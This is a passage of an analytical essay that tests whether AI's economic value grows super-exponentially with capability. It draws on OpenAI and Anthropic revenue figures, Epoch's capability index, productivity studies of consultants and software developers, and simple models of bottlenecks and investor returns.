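| July to August 2026 | over $40 billion | unnamed sources | over $65 billion | unnamed sources |
| End of September 2026 | almost $50 billion | unnamed source | about $71 billion | company |
| End of October 2026 | | | about $81 billion | company |

Anthropic's first three figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and its last two from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, which cites the company's disclosures. The figures for OpenAI in August and Anthropic in May come from Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*.

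OpenAI's September figure replaces a run rate of close to $70 billion, which several outlets reported at the end of that month. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) relayed the higher figure from Axios, which cited unnamed sources. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected it to $50 billion. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* carries a Reuters report in which an unnamed source said OpenAI had told investors the run rate was almost $50 billion.

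The gap seems to come from a difference in how the two companies count sales through partners. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the share the platform passes on. According to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*, the higher figure came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* relays a similar explanation from a person who spoke to CNBC. A tester should probably use $70 billion to compare the companies' size, but $50 billion to measure OpenAI's growth since 2023, because the earlier figures are presumably on OpenAI's usual basis.

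Accounting methods that differ by a constant factor give the same growth rates, and so the same elasticities. Switching between them partway through a series distorts both. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion at the end of 2025 and grew 2.5-fold in the next nine months on its usual basis, but the switch makes the growth look 3.5-fold.

Reported revenue is better evidence than a run rate, which may be based on a single good month. Anthropic has had to publish its revenue in an S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. An S-1 includes audited accounts for the company's recent full years, but figures for part of a year, such as those added in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), are normally unaudited.

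Press reports on the filing and on earlier investor documents give enough figures to reconstruct revenue for seven quarters. Fortune (2026) gives revenue for the second quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives it for the third quarter and first nine months of 2025. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives $4.59 billion for all of 2025. The first and last quarters of 2025 follow by subtraction.

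| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 2.1-fold |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8-fold |
| October to December 2025 | $2.05 billion | 1.5-fold |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.3-fold |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4-fold |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5-fold |

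Growth slowed through 2025, sped up sharply and then slowed again. Even in dollars, revenue rose less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second ($5.4 billion against $6.8 billion). The run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October, and three months of growth at that rate would again be a 1.5-fold increase.

The full revenue series looks more like a series of S-curves than super-exponential growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, suggests that growth may come in this form, with each curve beginning when models cross some threshold of usefulness. Coding agents may have crossed one in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. ChatGPT's launch was an earlier case. OpenAI's revenue went from about $28 million in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion during 2023, and then growth slowed to threefold in 2024. A tester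 who had only the quarters from October 2025 to June 2026 would see growth rising each time and might well report super-exponential value.

Altman's junior software engineer may be another such threshold. Crossing one steepens the curve for a while, but value would be super-exponential over a long range only if each threshold multiplied it by more than the last.

### Revenue against the capabilities index

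The other approach is to keep intelligence as a variable and plot the logarithm of revenue against the ECI, Epoch AI's index of results on many benchmarks. If value is exponential in ECI points, every tenfold rise in revenue takes the same number of points. If it is super-exponential, each tenfold rise takes fewer points than the one before.

The tester has to pair each revenue figure with an ECI score. This could be the best score on the same date, or the best score six months earlier, since customers need time to discover what a new model can do and build it into their work. The table uses scores from Epoch AI, with the last two entries in the right-hand column rounded.

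| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Best ECI score on that date | Best ECI score six months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | 126.2 | 126.2 |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | 142.7 | 130 |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | 154.7 | 148 |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | 166 | 158 |

In 2024, revenue tripled while the best score rose by 16.5 points. Tripling is 0.48 of a tenfold rise on a logarithmic scale, so at that rate a tenfold rise would correspond to 16.5 ÷ 0.48, or about 35 points. The next table shows the same calculation for each period, and for Anthropic and the two companies combined. The combined revenue up to the start of 2026 comes from You and Bye ($2.1 billion, $6.5 billion and $30 billion). For September 2026, it is the sum of the two companies' run rates, $121 billion.

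| ECI points per tenfold rise in revenue | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, same date | 35 | 23 | 28 |
| OpenAI, six months earlier | 8 | 34 | 25 |
| Anthropic, same date | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Anthropic, six months earlier | 4 | 19 | 11 |
| Both companies, same date | 34 | 18 | 19 |
| Both companies, six months earlier | 8 | 27 | 17 |

With scores from the same date, all three series bend upward between 2024 and 2025, as Altman predicts, and then run straight or bend slightly down. With scores from six months earlier, all three bend sharply down and then up. The results differ because OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 raised the best score from 130 to 142.7 in the second half of 2024, and the six-month lag moves that jump to 2025. A tester who hadn't fixed the lag beforehand could get either result.

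Smaller choices also change the shape of the curve. If OpenAI's figure is the superseded $70 billion, the last number in the top row is 21 instead of 28, and the curve keeps bending upward instead of turning down. Taking the later scores from Epoch's straight line of 14 points a year, starting at o1-mini, smooths out the timing of releases. The top row then becomes 31, 27 and 26, a mild upward bend.

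Four points are too few to separate these possibilities. A curve with an adjustable level, slope, bend and lag has four parameters, so it can fit four points almost perfectly whatever the true relationship is. Anthropic's quarterly figures give more points, but most of them fall within one burst of growth and one slowdown.

The result also depends on measuring intelligence with the ECI. METR's time horizon grew roughly 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI's run rate grew 12.5-fold between the end of 2023 and February 2026. Revenue therefore grew roughly as the square root of the time horizon, so on this measure value grew less than linearly with intelligence.

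### The tenfold rise per 15 points

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a relationship of this kind in one version of its model. The group wants to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its methods is to guess how high the leading company's revenue would be at that point, then extrapolate revenue to estimate when it will reach that level. For this, the group treats annualised revenue as an exponential function of the ECI. In August 2026, it reported that revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

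That figure of 15 points per tenfold rise in revenue is close to what Anthropic's record alone gives. From January 2024 to September 2026, Anthropic's run rate grew about 800-fold while the best ECI score rose by 40 points, or roughly 14 points per tenfold rise. But OpenAI was the larger company for most of that time. The larger company's revenue grew from OpenAI's $2 billion at the end of 2023 to Anthropic's $71 billion in September 2026, which works out to about 26 points per tenfold rise. The forecasters note that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and they put the ECI's current growth at 15 points a year, so their figure may just combine those two rates. They expect Anthropic to slow down soon, and their median estimates of its current growth are five- to sevenfold a year. With the ECI growing 15 points a year, that would be about 18 to 21 points per tenfold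 rise.

The model can't provide evidence on the third observation because its formula assumes that value is exponential in the ECI. It also assumes a version of the first observation, that the ECI is linear in the logarithm of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods). Together, these assumptions make revenue a power law in effective compute, as derived above.

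One can estimate the exponent from the growth rates given earlier. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods contribute another 2.7-fold, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. A tenfold rise in revenue over the same year gives an exponent of 0.92. With the higher estimate of 5.3-fold for methods, the exponent is 0.73. Either figure would mean that revenue grows more slowly than effective compute, though a developer pays directly only for the training compute, not for the gains from better methods.

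The forecasters acknowledge that their relationship omits the share of compute a company uses to serve customers and its profit margin on that work. Both affect revenue, and neither has to change with capability. The forecasters add that revenue might not be exponential in the ECI even if both stayed constant, and they try to account for all this when choosing parameters.

### Growth that has other causes

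Two quantities that both rise steadily over time will always correlate closely, even if neither affects the other. Because the best ECI score has risen steadily, a graph of the logarithm of revenue against that score looks nearly the same as a graph of the logarithm of revenue against the date.

Comparing changes is a stricter test. If capability drives revenue, revenue should grow fastest when capability improves most. The best ECI score rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and 12 in 2025, yet the combined revenue of the two companies grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.6-fold in 2025. With a six-month lag, the ECI gains are 4 and 18 points, so the larger gain falls in the year when revenue grew faster. Two years are too few to settle whether capability drives revenue, but the comparison shows that little of the close fit comes from revenue responding to improvements in the models.

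Diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology to new users, could produce much of the growth by itself. If developers released no new models for a year, revenue would probably still grow, because many companies have barely begun to use the existing ones. You and Bye consider this almost certain. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* that Friar also sees a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value that companies are capturing. If she is right, some future revenue will come from existing models, but in a plot of revenue against the ECI it will appear to come from later ones.

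In the year to August 2026, OpenAI's run rate rose about threefold, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. That month, the company said its products reached more than a billion weekly users and two million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier, so revenue per user rose only about 1.5-fold. With models improving by 14 ECI points a year, a tenfold rise took roughly 29 points if better models caused all the revenue growth, but roughly 75 if they caused only the growth in revenue per user. The true figure is probably in between, because better models also attract new users.

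We can use Anthropic's filing to exclude the effect of new customers. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent at the end of September, meaning that existing customers spent around nine times as much as a year earlier. Its total revenue over the previous twelve months had grown 13-fold, so most of the growth came from existing customers. This is better evidence for the effect of capability than growth in customer numbers, though diffusion also happens inside companies, as a tool spreads from one team to the rest of the staff.

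Revenue also grows when a company finds new ways to charge. Friar describes OpenAI's expansion from consumer subscriptions to workplace plans, usage-based pricing, commerce and advertising. Showing ads to free ChatGPT users brings in money without improving the model.

A company's revenue also depends on its rivals. Suppose two developers split a $100 billion market equally, and one releases a slightly better model that raises its share to 70 per cent. Its revenue rises by 40 per cent, although customers as a whole may have gained very little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter because its models had fallen behind competitors such as GPT-6 Astra in practical quality, and he expects growth to pick up again. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and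 costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss.

Combining the two companies removes most of this effect, since together they seem to make up more than half of the market. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion a year for all generative AI in June 2026, adjusted to avoid double-counting sales. An industry-wide total would be better still, but it would require figures on a single accounting basis, with purchases between AI companies removed.

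Revenue also can't keep rising at an increasing rate, because customers have only so much money. If frontier AI revenue tripled annually, it would equal the current world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye, who stress that this isn't a reasonable forecast. The revenue curve would have to bend downward on a logarithmic scale well before then, unless the economy grew enormously. A downward bend in the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that the benefits of greater intelligence had stopped growing super-exponentially.

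The benefits and the revenue can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for a piece of work that an AI model does for $10. The developer receives $10 and the customer gains $90. If competition cuts the price to $1 the next year, the customer gains $99 while the developer's revenue from that work falls by 90 per cent. Prices for newly reached levels of capability have fallen about that fast, so the gap between revenue and value may be large. If customers' share of the benefit has grown over time, value has grown faster than revenue, and could bend upward even if revenue follows a straight line. The reverse could happen if developers' share has grown.

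## Testing super-exponential value on work and productivity

Customers can gain from AI even while a developer's revenue falls, so a test of Altman's third observation should also look at what people get done with AI. Output per worker, shipped products, company earnings and what users would pay each measure part of "socioeconomic value". Researchers have measured most of these only once or twice, which isn't enough to show whether the trend curves.

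### The case for rising value

An assistant that helps with part of a job is worth at most what it adds to the output of the people doing that job. If it doubles the output of a company's 100 engineers, the company gains the equivalent of 100 more. A system that does the whole job doesn't need an engineer, so the company can run as many copies as it can pay for and find work for. The second system could be worth a hundred times as much as the first, even if the two are close on any scale of intelligence.

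Gradual improvement in a model can produce such a jump. IBM's *AI’s advance is steady, not sudden, study finds* reports on MIT research that analysed more than 17,000 evaluations of AI on text-based work and found gradual gains across many tasks at once. Models did a minimally sufficient job, without human edits, on roughly half to three-quarters of the tasks. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. A model that succeeds at 75 per cent of tasks then finishes about 6 per cent of jobs. At 85 per cent it finishes about 20 per cent, and at 95 per cent about 60 per cent.

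The second ten-point gain in task success adds nearly three times as many finished jobs as the first. But the share of finished jobs grows 3.5-fold with the first gain and 3-fold with the second, which is slightly slower than exponential growth. More reliable work is therefore not enough to make value super-exponential. The argument also needs AI to go from assisting a fixed number of workers to running as any number of copies.

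AI that speeds up AI research could also make value compound, because part of a model's value would then lie in the better models it helps to create. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. For that, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

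- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives 1.
- **The response of capability** is how far the ECI rises as algorithms improve. They estimate 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 15 points for a tenfold gain.
- **The response of research** is how much each additional ECI point adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this directly.

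With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that gain is roughly 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they seem to be strengthening.

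Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold gain is self-reported and, in their view, very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers gave gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. The threshold could also be lower. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate, and the conclusion would reverse. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

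A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. If each unit of progress leads to another s units, where s is the strength of the loop, and those lead to s² more, the total is 1/(1 − s). Strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give totals of 1.25, 1.7, 2.5 and 5, so equal increases in strength multiply progress by a rising factor. The estimate of 9 per cent against a threshold of 15 corresponds to a strength of about 0.6. If the strength rises steadily with intelligence, this mechanism could produce the curve Altman describes.

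However, the loop multiplies progress in algorithms, and better algorithms don't automatically create economic value. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, especially in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. If a capability index weights such work heavily, the index could rise faster than economic output. A plot of value against the index would then bend downward even while AI research was speeding up.

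### When the slowest step limits output

Most jobs consist of several tasks that all have to be done. Suppose a piece of software takes five hours to write and five hours to check. In the table below, each step up in capability makes AI ten times faster at writing. At first only people can do the checking, but from the third step AI can do it too.

| Capability | Writing time (hours) | Checking time (hours) | Jobs finished in 10 hours | Base-10 logarithm |
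|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 198 | 2.30 |

While people do the checking, even instant writing can't more than double output. Data from steps 0 to 2 would show value flattening, data from steps 1 to 3 would look super-exponential, and data from steps 2 to 4 would look exponential. The same process produces all three results, so value could still jump after a flat stretch or flatten after a jump.

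AI research has such steps too. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. Progress is fast at first, then stalls once the other algorithm accounts for nearly all the training cost. Improvement to a single step can also reach a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

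The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The first three rows of the table correspond to an elasticity of 0.5. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software development.

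At 0.25, the limit is much tighter. If AI output and human effort start with equal weights, output Y is

Y = (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where a is the AI's contribution and h the human one, both starting at 1. Doubling a while h stays at 1 raises output by 21 per cent. Raising a without limit raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, but for any elasticity below 1 there is some ceiling.

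### Experiments with models of different sizes

The most direct test is to randomly assign people models of different capability and measure what they produce. Merali (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They worked on tasks from their own profession, such as revising a report on a company's expansion or analysing an A/B test, either without AI or with one of 13 models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali paid participants $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 if it was good, as judged by experienced professionals.

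Access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81 per cent, but differences between models mattered much less. Ten times the training compute was associated with about 6 per cent less time per task, but this was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). Models released a year later saved a further 8 per cent, which was significant. However, Merali assigned the group without AI the same date as a model released in November 2022, so the yearly figure may partly reflect the benefit of having any model.

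In Merali's earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, again with 13 models. A tenfold increase in compute made them 12.3 per cent faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1 per cent. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as others.

If speed rises by a fixed percentage with every tenfold increase in compute, it follows a power law, so if Altman's first observation holds, speed is exponential in intelligence, not super-exponential. But Merali fitted a straight line to the logarithm of task time, so the exponential shape was built into the formula. The experiments are better evidence of the effect's size than of its shape, and a gain of 6 to 16 per cent per worker for ten times the compute is small.

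Merali also had experts grade the quality of what the models produced by themselves on the tasks that needed no outside tools. The models' average grade on a seven-point scale rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. Those working with AI improved the drafts of weak models but made those of the strongest models worse.

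This fits the bottleneck argument, with the human user as the slowest step. A jump in value is also still possible, because on these tasks an employer with the best model would have got better work from the model alone. That may not hold for longer projects or tasks with more tools. Merali's participants used plain chatbots, and on tasks requiring several steps with outside software, the gains from AI were small and not statistically significant.

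Merali uses the results to project a gain of about 20 per cent in US productivity over ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 per cent), the average productivity gain on those tasks (175 per cent) and labour's share of costs (57 per cent). The 175 per cent comes from extending the 8 per cent yearly saving five years ahead, to the middle of the decade. This extension is again steady exponential growth, and the calculation assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays the same.

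OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks are based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and 220 of the tasks are public. The quality of the best models' work was approaching that of the experts, and performance had improved roughly linearly over time. The best ECI score has also risen roughly linearly over time, so quality on GDPval has probably risen by about the same amount for each ECI point, which is slower than exponential growth. But GDPval measures quality rather than economic value, and a small improvement that makes a deliverable usable without further work may be worth far more than earlier improvements.

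*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how much remote work AI can automate. This is closer to the threshold argument than a measure of output quality. But the share of work automated can't exceed 100 per cent, so it has to flatten eventually, whatever happens to the value of the work. A tester could partly avoid this by weighting each project by what a client would pay for it and adding harder projects as models improve.

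### From code to software that people use

Companies have gone furthest in using AI in software development, where developers leave records of each stage of their work. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, a pull request asks colleagues to review changes and add them to the project, and a release is a packaged version for users. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work independently.

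| Stage | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Measuring value in lines of code would show a 17-fold gain, but counting releases would show only 30 per cent. The gain shrinks further after release. More new apps appeared from mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people need more time to find them. The data can't show which, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

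The three generations of tools also give a rough scale of capability. Commits rose to 1.4 times their original level with autocomplete, 2.4 times with the addition of agents that work alongside the developer, and 2.8 times with independent agents. These steps multiply commits by 1.4, 1.7 and 1.2. The multiplier doesn't rise steadily, but nobody knows whether the steps in capability were equal.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single software company in more detail. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

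Pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times their earlier level in April 2026. After controlling for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate a gain of 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The elasticity of output with respect to this spending was therefore about 0.18, far below the 1 needed for output to grow as fast as spending. Some of the new spending replaced an older tool, so total AI spending grew less than 20-fold. The extra money may also have been well spent, since $856 is little compared with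 an engineer's monthly pay. But another tenfold increase would be harder to justify at the same elasticity.

The bottleneck was code review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mostly with automated review, which grew from covering about 19 per cent of pull requests to about 84 per cent. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, although that is a crude measure of quality.

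Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. AI agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more code needed revision, so software output did not increase as much as coding productivity. The company that He and colleagues studied has begun to automate the checking step as well. If automated review proves reliable, another step, such as deciding what to build, will limit output.

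These studies show how far gains in one task carry through to output, but testing the third observation requires measuring output at several levels of model capability. When He and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of three new models, they couldn't separate them from the general rise in use. They found an equally large apparent effect for an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model came out. A company could separate the two by giving randomly chosen teams a new model a few months before the rest.

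### Earnings and what users would pay

Effects on whole companies are harder to detect. In a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found that only 39 per cent of respondents reported any effect of AI on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. McKinsey's next survey ran in May and June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

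ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that 44 per cent of the organisations using AI were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38 per cent a year earlier, but that financial returns still lagged behind adoption. Eight in ten respondents in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) said AI had improved their own productivity. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* attributes the gap between faster tasks and company results partly to the time people spend checking AI's work and partly to many companies not measuring the productivity of office work at all.

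The share of companies reporting that AI affected their earnings can't show whether value is accelerating, because it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If 39 companies in 100 each gained 1 per cent in earnings one year and 10 per cent the next, the total gain would rise tenfold while the survey result stayed the same. McKinsey's respondents also estimate the effect themselves, and AI's contribution to earnings is difficult to separate from everything else that changed in a year.

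In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. These effects are very small compared with the growth in AI companies' revenue. If the executives are right, the economic value of AI so far is either concentrated in a few companies or not recorded in company accounts.

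Part of it does lie outside those accounts. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. A free chatbot can produce a large surplus without adding any revenue. One way to estimate it is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product for a month. Cunningham and colleagues report that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used online choice experiments of this kind for AI chatbots, and estimated that consumer surplus is substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

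That supports the view that revenue understates value, but one estimate can't show the shape of the curve. A tester could find the shape by randomly assigning people models of different capability and asking how much money they would accept to give them up. Suppose the answers averaged $10 a month for a model with an ECI score of 130, $20 for 140 and $40 for 150. Each ten points would double the value, so value would be exponential. If the last figure were $80, the multiplier would have risen from two to four, as the third observation predicts. The sample would have to include people who use AI for demanding work, because someone who only wants recipes may not notice the difference between the two most capable models.

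This measure leaves out effects on people other than the user. A better chatbot may help one job applicant at the expense of another, or make it easier to send convincing spam. Altman's word "socioeconomic" presumably covers harms as well as benefits, in which case the total would be lower than the sum of what individual users would accept.

### How long to wait for an effect

A flat response doesn't refute the claim if companies haven't had time to adapt. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI. It reached 1.5 times its previous level after three months and about twice that level after nine, in the estimates that include the whole company's upward trend. A study that ended in the first month would have missed most of the gain. The effect was also much larger in newer parts of the company's code (44 per cent) than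 in older parts (12 per cent, not significant), so a company with a lot of old code may need longer.

Past technologies took longer still. He and colleagues cite research showing that computer investments from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where companies also reorganised work and trained staff. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that Demirer's team sees current organisations as the most likely reason AI's benefits are still small. In earlier technological revolutions, the big gains came mostly from new companies rather than from old ones that added the technology to existing routines.

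The delay matters more than usual for AI because the models change so quickly. Executives surveyed in 2026 about the previous three years were describing experience that began with the chatbots of 2023. With the best score rising 14 ECI points a year, a company that takes two years to adapt to a model is getting the value of one 28 points below the current best. Its results may show what the older model was worth, but they can't yet show whether later models are worth disproportionately more.

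Appealing to delays can also make the claim impossible to refute, since any failure can be blamed on too short a wait. The tester should therefore choose the waiting period before collecting the data, perhaps one year for individual developers and three for whole companies. New companies organised around AI from the start would be a cleaner test, because they have fewer old routines to change. If their output per worker still rose by a smaller factor with each successive equal step in capability, slow adoption would be a poor explanation. The tester would also need to record which parts of the work people still do, because automating the last of them could make output accelerate again.

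## Whether exponentially growing investment follows

Investment could keep growing without super-exponential value, though Altman presents its continued growth as a consequence of that value. If revenue grows only as fast as spending, investors who were satisfied with the initial return have no reason to stop. OpenAI's revenue grew roughly as fast as its compute from 2023 to 2025.

Even if the value is super-exponential, investment can keep growing exponentially only if investors keep a large enough share of that value, earn it before what they paid for becomes obsolete, and find enough chips, electricity and money for the next round. *Three Observations* moves from value to investment in two sentences, without mentioning any of these conditions.

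### The share that investors keep

In the invented example below, amounts are in millions of dollars. Each tenfold increase in investment multiplies total value by a rising factor (15, then 16, then 17), so value is super-exponential in intelligence if the first observation holds. But competition halves the investors' share of that value each time.

| Investment | Total value | Investors' share | Investors' return per dollar |
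|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20% | $2.00 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 10% | $1.50 |
| 1,000 | 24,000 | 5% | $1.20 |
| 10,000 | 408,000 | 2.5% | $1.02 |

At the next step, investors would lose money even if value grew 18-fold. Their return would start to recover only if value grew more than 20-fold.

Some observers think the share going to model developers will be small. The economist Brad DeLong argues in a post, *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, that if the best model's edge over the rest has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, the money will go to companies that adapt models to a customer's own data. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The AI research newsletter Interconnects agrees that a task becomes far cheaper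 once an open model can do it, but adds that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and that many people still pay for them.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a leading developer can keep a fair amount of its revenue as profit, at least for a while. Its adjusted operating margin rose from minus 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 19 per cent in the second, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). This margin excludes pay in shares, which is a real cost to investors. Nearly half of the company's revenue also passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for customers.

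### How long a model can earn

GPT-4 had the best ECI score for about a year. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Once an open-weight model catches up, any company with enough chips can offer it without having paid to develop it.

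Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns a gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) of $200 million a month at launch. Its use stays constant, and its profit falls in line with the market price of its level of capability. If that price falls f-fold a year and the opening profit is g a year, the total gross profit after T years is

g(1 − f^(−T)) / ln f.

The table uses g = $2.4 billion.

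| Time on the market | Profit if the price falls 3-fold a year | Profit if the price falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | $0.30 billion | $0.28 billion |
| Four months | $0.67 billion | $0.56 billion |
| Eight months | $1.13 billion | $0.82 billion |
| One year | $1.46 billion | $0.94 billion |
| No limit | $2.18 billion | $1.04 billion |

At constant prices, the developer would recover its $1 billion in five months. That would take nearly seven months if the price fell threefold a year and almost 17 if it fell tenfold, and in the tenfold case the developer would never earn more than about $42 million beyond the model's cost. If all its customers switched to open-weight models after four months, the developer would lose money at either rate. To break even in those four months, it would need an initial profit of about $300 million a month in the threefold case and $360 million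 in the tenfold case.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch puts the average gap at 8 ECI points, which would take nearly seven months to close at the index's usual 14 points a year. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. With a lag of eight months, the model makes money if the price falls threefold a year, but still doesn't if it falls tenfold.

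The example probably understates earnings in some other ways. If customers' use of the model tripled over a year while the price fell tenfold, profit would fall only 3.3-fold, close to the middle column. Prices also seem to fall more slowly as a capability ages, which would raise late earnings. And a company doesn't necessarily lose customers when its model loses the ECI lead, especially if the new leader is also its own and subscribers switch to it.

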